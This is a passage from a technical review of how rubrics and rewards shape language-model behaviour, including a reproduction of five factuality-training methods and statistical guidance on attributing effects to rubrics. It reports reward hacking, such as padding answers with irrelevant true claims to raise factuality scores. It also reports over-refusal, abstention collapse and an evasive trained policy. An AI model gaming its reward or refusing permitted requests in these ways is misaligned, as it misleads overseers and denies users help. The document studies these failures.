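| States which part of the request the answer does not fulfil | Vague answers that look complete |
| Gives a reason specific to the request | Bare refusals and stock explanations |
| Provides usable help with a safer task, where one exists | Offers of help that lead nowhere |
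| Does not condemn the user for an ambiguous request | Moralising, especially towards people in distress |
| Contains no detail that makes the harmful act materially easier, including in the alternative | Leakage through general or partial answers |

A response that fails the last criterion should fail overall, so that a good explanation can't make up for dangerous detail. The other criteria can add to the score. The third needs its exception because the model may have little to offer a user who has announced a plan to hurt someone, and a rubric that always requires an alternative would push the model to invent one.

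The most useful of these criteria may be the hardest for AI graders to apply. On 77 refusals, the grader used by Li and colleagues agreed with human labels 97% of the time about whether a refusal contained an apology, but only 83% of the time about whether it provided an actual alternative. Even when applied correctly, the second criterion only requires an alternative to be present, so a stock list of helplines would pass whether or not it suited the user's problem.

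## Do reported factuality gains survive an equal comparison?

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who designed a reward also chose the base model, questions and judge used to test it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual, then compared them on equal terms. None of the five reproduced in full, and when the researchers applied each one to the same model, none improved it substantially.

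### The five methods

Two of the methods are offline, meaning the model learns from answers that developers collected and labelled beforehand. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses direct preference optimisation on pairs of the model's own answers. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and collects new answers between its three rounds of training.

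The other three are online, so the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward scores them. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also uses GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation. The reproduction calls this method FactGRPO. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO, an older algorithm.

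| Method | What it rewards | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A larger share of supported claims on factual requests, and separately, following the instruction | Biography precision of 47.9%, against 42.3% with standard training |
| FactAlign | Answers with F1@100 above 0.75, and sentences in which every claim is supported | F1@100 for Gemma 2B rises from 61.7 to 86.5 |
| KnowRL | 2 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining, −1 for an error, plus credit for correct format and for supported claims in the model's reasoning | Wrong answers on SimpleQA fall from 78.0% to 57.7% |
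| FactGRPO | Share of supported claims, plus 0.1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's | Average precision rises from 45.0% to 68.1% |
| FAITH | 1 for a right answer, plus −2 to 2 depending on whether the model seems to know the answer and gives it consistently | Right answers to questions the model knows reach 74.3%, against 61.5% with ordinary fine-tuning |

The second term in FAITH's published formula depends only on the question, although it looks like a reward for honesty. It gives the same amount to a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal to the same question. Their total rewards differ only by the point for a right answer, so a guess never earns less than "I don't know".

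### Rebuilding each method in its original setting

In the first stage, Amatya and colleagues used each method's original type of model, along with its code, data and trained checkpoints where the developers had released them. They replaced or left out what was missing. The table compares the main results, in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced | Main difference in the reproduction |
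|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography precision over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 | Substitute reward models |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% | Substitute reward models, newer judge |
| FactAlign, gain in F1@100, released Llama checkpoint | +7.3 | +2.7 | Newly generated test questions |
| FactAlign, gain in F1@100, retrained Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 | No general-purpose preference data |
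| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released checkpoint | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% | None in training |
| FactGRPO, gain in biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 | 11% of the training steps |
| FAITH, average gain from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 | About a tenth of the training questions |

The researchers reproduced about half of FLAME's published factuality gain but could not confirm its claim that helpfulness doesn't suffer. FLAME's win rate was 37.7%, meaning the judge usually preferred the model with standard training. FLAME's developers never released their reward models, so the researchers had the 70-billion-parameter model judge its own answers for instruction following. They can't tell whether this substitution caused the drop in helpfulness, which means the result doesn't refute the claim either.

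FactAlign's released checkpoint made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. The failed retraining is weaker evidence about the method, because it left out the general-purpose preference data normally used alongside the factual data. Huang and Chen had already reported that FactAlign gains nothing without the general-purpose data. Most of their large published gain came from longer answers, as the number of claims doubled from 67 to 135 while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

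KnowRL's result reproduced almost exactly, but its checkpoint answered fewer questions correctly than the original model. The original model attempted 449 of 500 SimpleQA questions and got nine right, while the KnowRL checkpoint attempted 35 and got two right. The abstention rate rose from 10% to 93%. The score nearly tripled because the metric leaves abstentions out of the denominator.

The paper's own figures show a milder version of the same pattern. In a test by Ren and colleagues, errors fell by 20 points and abstentions rose by 20, while the share of right answers stayed at 1.7%. Fewer errors are still worth having, and abstaining makes sense under this reward because answering scores better only when the model is more than 67% likely to be right, far above these models' accuracy. But the method's distinctive feature, checking the claims in the model's reasoning, contributed little.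 Errors still fell to 60.7% when the reward left out that check, but stayed at 78.7% when abstaining lost a point instead of earning one.

KnowRL is also sensitive to its settings. With the learning rate given in the paper and an initial stage of imitation, the retrained model declined to answer 0.2% of questions late in training. With the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times higher, it declined at least 98%, a case of the abstention collapse described earlier.

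FAITH's retrained model almost never refused, even though FAITH's estimator classified 17% to 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown to the model. The formula predicts so few refusals, so shorter training is unlikely to be the cause. The reproduction also lacked FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents, but that stage added only about half a point to average precision in the original Llama results.

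### The same model, tests and judge

In the second stage, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They kept each method's imitation stage, then applied its reward or preference training through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. Every model generated text by taking the most probable word at each step.

GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA. VeriScore checked the claims in about 490 biographies and 250 answers to factual requests from AlpacaEval (the Alpaca-Fact set). The last two columns give precision before and after the researchers removed claims that did not address the request.

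| Model | SimpleQA: right, wrong, abstained | TruthfulQA: right | Supported claims per biography | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4%, 15.4%, 81.2% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2%, 11.7%, 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 3.2%, 15.5%, 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
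| KnowRL | 3.2%, 14.6%, 82.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2%, 53.4%, 41.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9%, 95.1%, 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model on short questions. On long answers, only two methods were, both after filtering. FactGRPO raised the F1 score for biographies from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain was no longer significant when the recall setting $K$ was 23 instead of 20. FAITH had higher precision on biographies only because it wrote almost nothing.

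Some methods made the model worse. FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA, and KnowRL's biographies were significantly less precise. Counting only right answers hides the harm on SimpleQA. FactGRPO and FAITH both got slightly more questions right than the untrained model, but FactGRPO more than tripled the share of wrong answers, and FAITH answered every question and got 95% wrong. With one point deducted per error, the untrained model scores −12 out of 100, FactGRPO −48 and FAITH −90.

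Long answers are a less fair test of FAITH. Its training examples are short answers to quiz-like questions, and training the model to imitate them cut the average biography from 274 words to three before PPO began. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers within FAITH's scope because its developers, Dong and colleagues, present it as a general method. However, Dong and colleagues define their task as producing short answers to factual questions, so the biographies mostly show that the method shouldn't be used outside that task, and the SimpleQA result is stronger evidence against it.

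### True claims that don't answer the question

FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(S+U+1)$, where $S$ and $U$ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. This term doesn't require claims to be relevant. An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 15/21, or 0.71. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so the padded answer gets a higher total reward even if it loses all of that 0.1.

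In one run, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 for factuality.

Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and call this reward hacking. The reward permits it, but the evidence that training caused it is weaker, because FactGRPO was at the low end of the 36% to 46% range among all the models that wrote long answers. The original experiments are better evidence of the danger. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained for the full length with rewards for precision and detail but none for relevance, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 38.3 per answer, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time.

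Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that answered at length, including the untrained one. The true drops are probably smaller. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where both agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

### Reward design against training method

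The online and offline methods performed similarly in the common test, apart from the large losses by FactGRPO and FAITH. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters less than the reward. Their results are better evidence that this choice matters little than that the reward matters more, because the main changes had already appeared after the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's model got 23.6% of TruthfulQA questions right after imitation and 23.1% after reinforcement learning, while FAITH's got 16.5% and 17.0%. Changing FactGRPO's reward also had no detectable effect. The researchers trained it twice, once without the relevance term by mistake and once with it, and the two models got the same grade on about 80% of short questions.

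The full-length runs by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give better evidence about the reward. Their offline and online models had almost the same precision, 67.8% and 68.1%, but win rates of 37.8% and 54.4% against the original model. The online reward included relevance, while the offline pairs were chosen for precision. With a reward for precision alone, the online model's win rate was 43.5%. About two thirds of the gap in win rate therefore came from the relevance term, and at most one third from training online.

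### How evaluation choices move the scores

Three choices in the evaluation each changed scores by more than any method improved them:

- **The judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, while the largest gain from any method was 1.9 points.
- **The evidence.** Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search did.
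- **The recall setting.** With $K$ at 5, the untrained model's biographies had an F1 of 0.442. With $K$ at 29, the same biographies scored 0.331.

Changing the judge mostly shifted all models' scores equally, which doesn't affect a comparison, and FactGRPO and FAITH still lost heavily on TruthfulQA under the second judge. Changing the evidence source is more worrying because it changed the models' order. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the untrained model's when checked against web search results, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia.

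Comparisons with published scores are even riskier. The researchers used a version of FactAlign's test with questions generated in 2026 instead of 2024, which moved scores for identical models by about 19 points. Even repeating the same evaluation adds noise. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

In the hand-labelled sample, the two researchers confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so the scores probably understate the models' accuracy.

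### Which failures count against the methods

A training run can only test a reward if it raises that reward. To check whether each method had done so, Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting for length where needed. The untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's on FLAME's own reward, and KnowRL's answers scored no higher than the untrained model's on KnowRL's reward. The lack of improvement in these two cases is therefore weak evidence about whether a higher reward would have made the model more factual.

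In the common test, the researchers also broke FLAME's central rule, which is to train a model on its own factual answers. They instead reused answers that Llama-2-70B had generated for the first stage. Lin and colleagues had found that training on answers from another source can make a model less factual. When they trained a model to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents over its own, its precision fell to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when both answers in each pair were its own.

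In KnowRL's common test, only the verdict on the final answer gave a useful signal on open-ended prompts. The model never produced the tags that the reward requires, and the check on its reasoning searched for Wikipedia pages with the question as their title.

The short run of reinforcement learning makes FactGRPO's small gains hard to interpret, but it can't explain why imitation alone barely helped Amatya and colleagues' model. Imitation raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5% in the original paper, but only from 35.1% to 35.3% when they used the released examples. Their untrained model started almost ten points higher, which suggests that the two evaluations differed. Even so, the missing gain casts some doubt on how well the result transfers.

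The common test's use of low-rank adapters is a weaker objection for KnowRL and FAITH, because both used them originally. The test covers only one small model and English prompts, with one training run for each of the five methods, so it can't show how larger models would respond or how much the results would vary between runs.

The most serious failures of the methods don't depend on retraining. Abstentions were behind KnowRL's higher score, which came from its developers' own checkpoint, and the problems with the FactGRPO and FAITH rewards follow from their formulas. Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about differences between the papers and the released materials, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. They supplied the data for the missing retrieval stage and confirmed that FAITH's Llama configuration was lost.

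## How can a change be credited to the rubric?

In the five-method reproduction, the largest changes in behaviour appeared during imitation training, before any reward applied. Anyone who compared only the untrained and final models would have credited those changes to the reward. To credit a change to the rubric, researchers need to know how the trained model would have behaved under a different rubric with everything else the same. They can't hold chance constant between two training runs, so they have to train a group of models under each rubric and compare the averages.

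### What counts as the rubric's effect

A rubric normally reaches the model through a grader. Let $Y(r, g)$ be the average over-refusal rate of models trained with rubric $r$ and grader $g$, with all other settings fixed. Two different effects are then of interest:

$$\text{effect of the rubric} = Y(r_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{old}}) - Y(r_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{effect of the whole system} = Y(r_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{new}}) - Y(r_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{old}})$$

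Developers need to know the system effect if they plan to replace the rubric and the grader together. If they want to use the new rubric with their own grader, they need to know the effect of the rubric alone and whether it varies between graders.

Even when the grader is fixed, it may respond to a rubric's length, order or choice of words as well as its requirements. One control is a paraphrase of the old rubric with exactly the same requirements. If the paraphrase changes the model as much as the new rubric does, the new requirements probably aren't the cause.

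### Rival causes and their controls

| Rival cause | How it can look like an effect of the rubric | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A newer model may know more or refuse less before training | Start from the same checkpoint |
| Prompt mix | More restricted prompts raise refusals under any rubric | Use the same prompts in the same order |
| Sampled answers | One dataset may contain abstentions or needless refusals that the other lacks | Label the same answers under both rubrics |
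| Demonstrations | Example answers can change behaviour before any reward applies | Use the same examples, or none |
| Rater pool | Different people may judge the same answer differently | Assign raters to rubrics at random |
| Grader | Another model may read the same criterion differently | Fix the grader's version and prompt |
| Algorithm | GRPO can erase a penalty that another algorithm keeps | Use the same algorithm and settings |
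| Training length | Refusals may rise or fall as training continues | Compare after the same number of updates |
| Reward scale | Larger rewards can outweigh the KL penalty | Match the spread of rewards on the starting model's answers |
| Answer length | Longer answers contain more claims and so more errors | Report results overall and under a common length limit |
| Random seed | Two runs with the same rubric can differ by several points | Train several models per rubric |
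| Evaluation judge | A judge may share the training grader's tastes | Use a different judge and rubric |

Controlling for sampled answers works only when the training data are fixed in advance. In online training, each policy generates its own answers, which diverge as soon as the two rubrics make the policies differ. That divergence is part of the rubric's effect, so only the starting policy and the sampling settings need to match.

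Changing the demonstrations alone can have a large effect. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests while still answering harmless prompts. They first took the example answers to the harmless prompts from an outside dataset. When they replaced these with Qwen3-8B's own answers, keeping almost all the same prompts, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. A team that had also rewritten its rubric could easily have credited the rubric with the fall.

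Human raters' labels can also change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data. If raters apply the old rubric in spring and the new one in autumn, a difference in their labels could come from drift or from the rubric. Collecting both sets of labels in the same weeks avoids this problem. Coyne separates raters' instructions from the choice of raters, the checks on their work and the way developers pool their judgements, and a test of the rubric should change only the instructions.

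### From relabelled answers to trained models

The easiest test needs no training. A grader labels the same answer pairs under both rubrics, and the researchers count how many labels reverse. They also have to run the old rubric twice, because graders don't always give the same label the second time. If the new rubric reverses 120 labels in 1,000 and a second pass with the old one reverses 50, much of the 120 is noise. The direction of the reversals also matters. If 60 are towards refusal and 60 away from it, the refusal rate may stay the same, but it would probably change if the split were 100 to 20.

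The pairs should come from the kind of request the developer cares about. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that changes to a rubric can preserve a judge's accuracy on a benchmark but still shift its labels elsewhere, which also shifts the behaviour of models trained on those labels.

Rubrics that score each answer separately produce no pair labels, but the same check can be applied to how they rank the answers within a group. The check should also count ties, because they give GRPO no training signal.

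Next, the researchers test each reward on answers that weren't used to build it. For factual questions, the set should include a plain right answer, a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The rewards for these imply an answering threshold, which the researchers can use to write down a prediction before training. If the new rubric raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5 but the trained model answers more questions, either training failed to optimise the reward or something other than the rubric changed. Repeating the test on answers from the trained models is also worthwhile, because training may produce answers unlike any the reward had scored before.

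Matched training runs, several per rubric, make sense only after that. If the new rubric is applied to a model that has already had some training, one group of runs should continue with the old rubric for the same number of updates. Otherwise, changes that extra training would have caused anyway will be credited to the new rubric.

Finally, a judge not used in training compares the models, using a different rubric or none. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small check of this kind, in which four AI judges and three people compared answers from a model before and after training. The people saw the answers in random order, without knowing which version had written them, and could call a tie.

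### Crossing the rubric with the grader

Researchers can test whether the rubric's effect depends on the grader by training models with each of the four combinations of two rubrics and two graders. The over-refusal rates below are invented.

| | Old rubric | New rubric | Effect of the new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grader | 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| Strong grader | 9% | 11% | +2 points |
| Effect of the strong grader | −1 point | −11 points | |

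The new rubric adds 12 points with the weak grader and 2 with the strong one. The 10-point difference between those effects is the interaction. The average effect, 7 points, does not match the effect with either grader. This pattern could arise if the weak grader misread a subtle criterion in the new rubric on permitted requests. Weak graders made most of their errors on such requests in OpenAI's experiments.

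A developer who replaced the rubric and the grader at once would see over-refusal rise from 10% to 11% and might conclude that neither mattered. That one-point rise can't be divided uniquely between them, because the effect of each change depends on which is made first. Changing the rubric first raises over-refusal by 12 points, and changing the grader then lowers it by 11. In the other order, the grader change lowers it by 1 point and the rubric change raises it by 2.

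Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many training runs. With $k$ runs in each cell and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the standard error of the interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, twice that of the average effect. Relabelling the same answer pairs under all four combinations takes far less work than training and will often reveal the interaction beforehand.

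Whether the rubric and the grader interact can also depend on the scale. If a rubric raises over-refusal from 10% to 20% with one grader and from 2% to 4% with another, the increases differ by 8 percentage points, but the rate doubles in both cases. Percentage points are usually the better choice here because they measure the change in the share of users who get a needless refusal.

### Comparing models at equal length and equal answer rate

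A rubric can change the number of errors in a model's answers by changing their length. Suppose answers average 10 sentences under the old rubric and 30 under the new one, and 5% of sentences are false under both. The average answer then contains 0.5 false sentences under the old rubric and 1.5 under the new one, a difference that disappears when errors are counted per sentence.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The unadjusted difference is the rubric's total effect, because the rubric caused the longer answers and users have to read the extra false sentences. The adjusted difference estimates how much of that effect would remain if answers had stayed the same length. Answer length is a rival cause only if something other than the rubric changed it, such as a different limit on response length.

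Refusals raise the same problem because they tend to be short. The models that Lyu and Rahmani trained on rule-based labels refused fewer harmless prompts than those trained on an AI judge's direct labels. They also reached the 200-token limit more often, on 70.6% of those prompts against 66.1% for the others. Comparing answers of equal length would mostly match refusals with refusals and full answers with full answers, and so lose much of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

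Comparing only answers that happen to be the same length introduces another distortion. A model trained with a rubric that favours brevity probably gives its few long answers to the hardest questions, whereas one trained with a rubric that favours detail may give long answers routinely. The comparison would then be between answers to different questions. It is better to give both models the same length limit and have them answer every question again.

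Answer rates need the same two comparisons. Unadjusted results include any change in how often the model abstains, while comparing models at the same point on their error curves, such as a 60% answer rate, excludes that change. If a rubric only moved the answering threshold, the models will differ in the first comparison but not in the second, though the change may still be worthwhile.

### How many prompts and how many training runs

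Suppose a new rubric raises over-refusal from 10% to 13%. For a test that would detect this 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, with different prompts for each model, the number of prompts per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.2031}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}770$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a comparison using them would detect a rise of this size less than a fifth of the time.

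The formula compares two particular models. The causal question concerns two rubrics, each of which could have produced many slightly different models depending on the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the order of the data and the sampling of answers. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs in percentage points, $d$ the difference to detect and $n$ the number of prompts per run, each rubric needs about

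$$k = \frac{2 \times 7.85}{d^2}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{1{,}016}{n}\right)$$

runs, where $1{,}016/n$ is the sampling noise from the prompts at these refusal rates. The table gives the result for the same three-point rise, with fresh prompts for every run. The formula is a little optimistic when it calls for only a handful of runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | 500 prompts per run | 1,770 prompts per run | Unlimited prompts |
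|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 runs | 3 runs | 2 runs |
| 2 points | 11 runs | 8 runs | 7 runs |
| 5 points | 48 runs | 45 runs | 44 runs |

Testing on more prompts can't replace doing more training runs with each rubric. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and each rubric gets only one run, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2.8 points between the two models, however many prompts they answer.

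*What Broke & Why* (2026) reaches similar numbers for a standard deviation of about 5 points: 16 runs for a five-point gain, 44 for three points and about 99 for two. It also warns against using the spread across prompts, or across checkpoints of one run, in the formula, because neither measures how much independent runs differ.

### How much training runs differ

Published estimates of the variation between training runs differ widely. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) repeated one preference-training run five times from the same checkpoint, and the resulting models refused between 13% and 16% of 100 harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. López-Ávila and colleagues trained three versions of their model with two seeds each. Between seeds, over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 points, but unsafe answers differed by no more than 2.3 points. In an extreme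 case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model trained on the same data scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, though random sampling of its answers contributed to that gap.

Variation between seeds also depends on the metric. For a 35-billion-parameter model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), differences between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe, but the language the model reasoned in barely changed across the same three seeds. A developer therefore needs to estimate this variation separately for over-refusal, because a stable accuracy score does not guarantee a stable refusal rate.

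The seeds are also worth checking, because a bug can stop them from taking effect. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that such a bug led three supposedly different runs to score exactly 51.18% accuracy. After the fix, the standard deviation for direct preference optimisation was 0.61 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.01 points in a 3-billion-parameter one. The whole study cost about 705 dollars in computing time, so repeated runs are affordable at least for small models.

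Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how easily a single run can mislead. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. One reward covered only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They then measured that dependence in three runs per reward:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
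|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

Each of the six results is statistically significant on its own. A researcher who had only the second run of each condition would report a large benefit from the bonus, and one who had only the third would report harm. The gap between the averages is about the size of its standard error, so three runs per condition are too few to tell whether the bonus worked.

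### Paired tests and multiple metrics

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. McNemar's test compares the models' refusal rates using only the prompts on which they disagree. If the new model alone refuses 5% of prompts and the old model alone refuses 2%, about 610 shared prompts are enough to detect the three-point difference. If the models' refusals were unrelated, pairing would not help and the number would return to about 1,770.

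Pairing prompts still doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) computed narrow intervals for single runs of a search model by resampling 15,000 test queries, but results from three seeds contradicted the ranking those intervals supported.

For a paired analysis across runs, researchers train one model per rubric with each seed and calculate the difference for each pair. With five pairs, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% interval used by Lyu and Rahmani is

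$$\bar d \pm 2.776\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{5}}$$

For example, differences of 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3 points average 3 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 5.0. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of 1.96 because five differences give only a rough estimate of the spread. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for variation across both runs and prompts by repeatedly drawing seeds at random, then drawing prompts within them, and recalculating the difference between methods each time.

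Several answers to the same prompt also shouldn't count as independent evidence. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested an interaction in refusals using 20 items with 84 answers each. Treating the answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.050. Resampling whole items raised it to 0.062, a small change that crosses the usual cut-off.

A rubric study usually reports many metrics, and some will move by chance. With ten independent metrics and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 40%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two are below their limits of 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third is above its limit of 0.025, so neither it nor the fourth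 counts as significant.

Corrections like this guard against false claims of benefit, but they make it easier to overlook harm. A finding of "no significant rise in over-refusal" may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. A developer who can tolerate a rise of up to 2 points should set that limit in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

### Experiments that changed the written principles

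Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-controlled test of a whole set of principles in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then turned the most widely accepted rules into a "public" constitution. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's standard constitution, with the same pretraining, helpfulness data, prompts, number of updates and random seeds.

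The public model appears to have refused some kinds of questions more often and others less often. On survey questions about political opinions, its answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the model declining more often to give an opinion. But it more readily answered contested questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public constitution's emphasis on objectivity could plausibly explain both changes.

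The evidence for these refusal findings is weaker than the design suggests. The researchers didn't report a refusal rate, and two of them wrote the contested questions to draw out differences. They also did only one training run per constitution. Using the same seed for both runs doesn't rule out chance differences, because the runs diverge once their labels differ. The public constitution included a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, but the study didn't test abstention directly.

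The results also cannot be credited to particular principles, because the two constitutions overlapped by about half and differed in many places at once, including in how often they repeated an idea. The word "harmless" appears six times in the standard constitution, while the researchers merged duplicates in the public one. The grader applies one randomly chosen principle to each comparison, so repeating an idea implicitly gives it more weight. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

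Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how the choice of principles affects a reward model. They trained two reward models using the same questions, answer pairs and AI grader, and changed only the principles the grader used to label the pairs. One model's labels came from principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, and the other's came from general principles about what is best for humanity. The model trained with specific principles was somewhat better at detecting those traits, while the one trained with general principles did better on broader tests of harmlessness, which neither model had been trained for.

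Their trained policies are harder to compare because the reward models behind them were also trained on different questions, answer pairs and other data. One policy trained on the general principles became evasive after about 250 updates. A second policy trained on the same principles plus human judgements of helpfulness did not, so the missing helpfulness data explains the evasiveness better than the principles' vague wording does.

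Changing the evaluation reversed the ranking of these models. An AI model that scored harmfulness on an absolute scale rated the evasive policy least harmful. But the researchers had told crowdworkers to mark down evasion when both answers were harmless, and the crowdworkers came to rate that policy worse on harmlessness as training went on.

The smallest change is in *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which added seven words to a rubric's clause on factual grounding. The new version called for claims based on the supplied information or "explicitly sourced common knowledge". The model receives the rubric's text alongside fixed preference pairs during part of training and works without it afterwards. The rubric doesn't determine the pairs' labels. Starting from one model, the researchers did two further training runs that differed only in the clause, with the same pairs, settings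 and seed.

| Test | Before | Continued with the old clause | Continued with the new clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning tasks | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality out of 10 | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |

Compared with continued training on the old clause (the middle column), the new clause made nearly no difference to reasoning and may have improved conversation quality. Without that column, the new clause would seem to have raised the reasoning score by almost three points and slightly lowered conversation quality. One run per version is too few to confirm the effects relative to the old clause, and none of the tests directly measured factual accuracy, which was the subject of the edit.

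### Experiments with human raters

None of these three studies had people label the training data by the principles that changed. Human raters may interpret the same wording differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive and a third practical. Each can be consistent, so asking each rater again wouldn't reveal the disagreement. A new instruction may therefore change which quality raters judge, as well as how strictly they judge it.

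In controlled studies reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Changing only the question they were asked brought their choices closer to the intended standard, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Training people in the standard, or showing them the quantities it depends on, worked more reliably. For one of the standards, however, the training did not carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired.

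*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers a closer parallel to language-model rubrics. The same raters labelled three similar sets of answer pairs with increasing support. When they saw only the conversation and the answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of the qualities wanted, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other AI models as well. The three sets had already produced reward models that differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the guidelines is hard to distinguish from a difference between the sets. The benefit of the tools is much clearer, which suggests that raters were limited more by their ability to check answers than by a lack of guidance on what to value.

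Neither study trained language models on the different labels to compare their behaviour. A direct test would randomly assign raters from one pool to two sets of instructions, give them the same answer pairs and tools, and train several policies on each set of labels.
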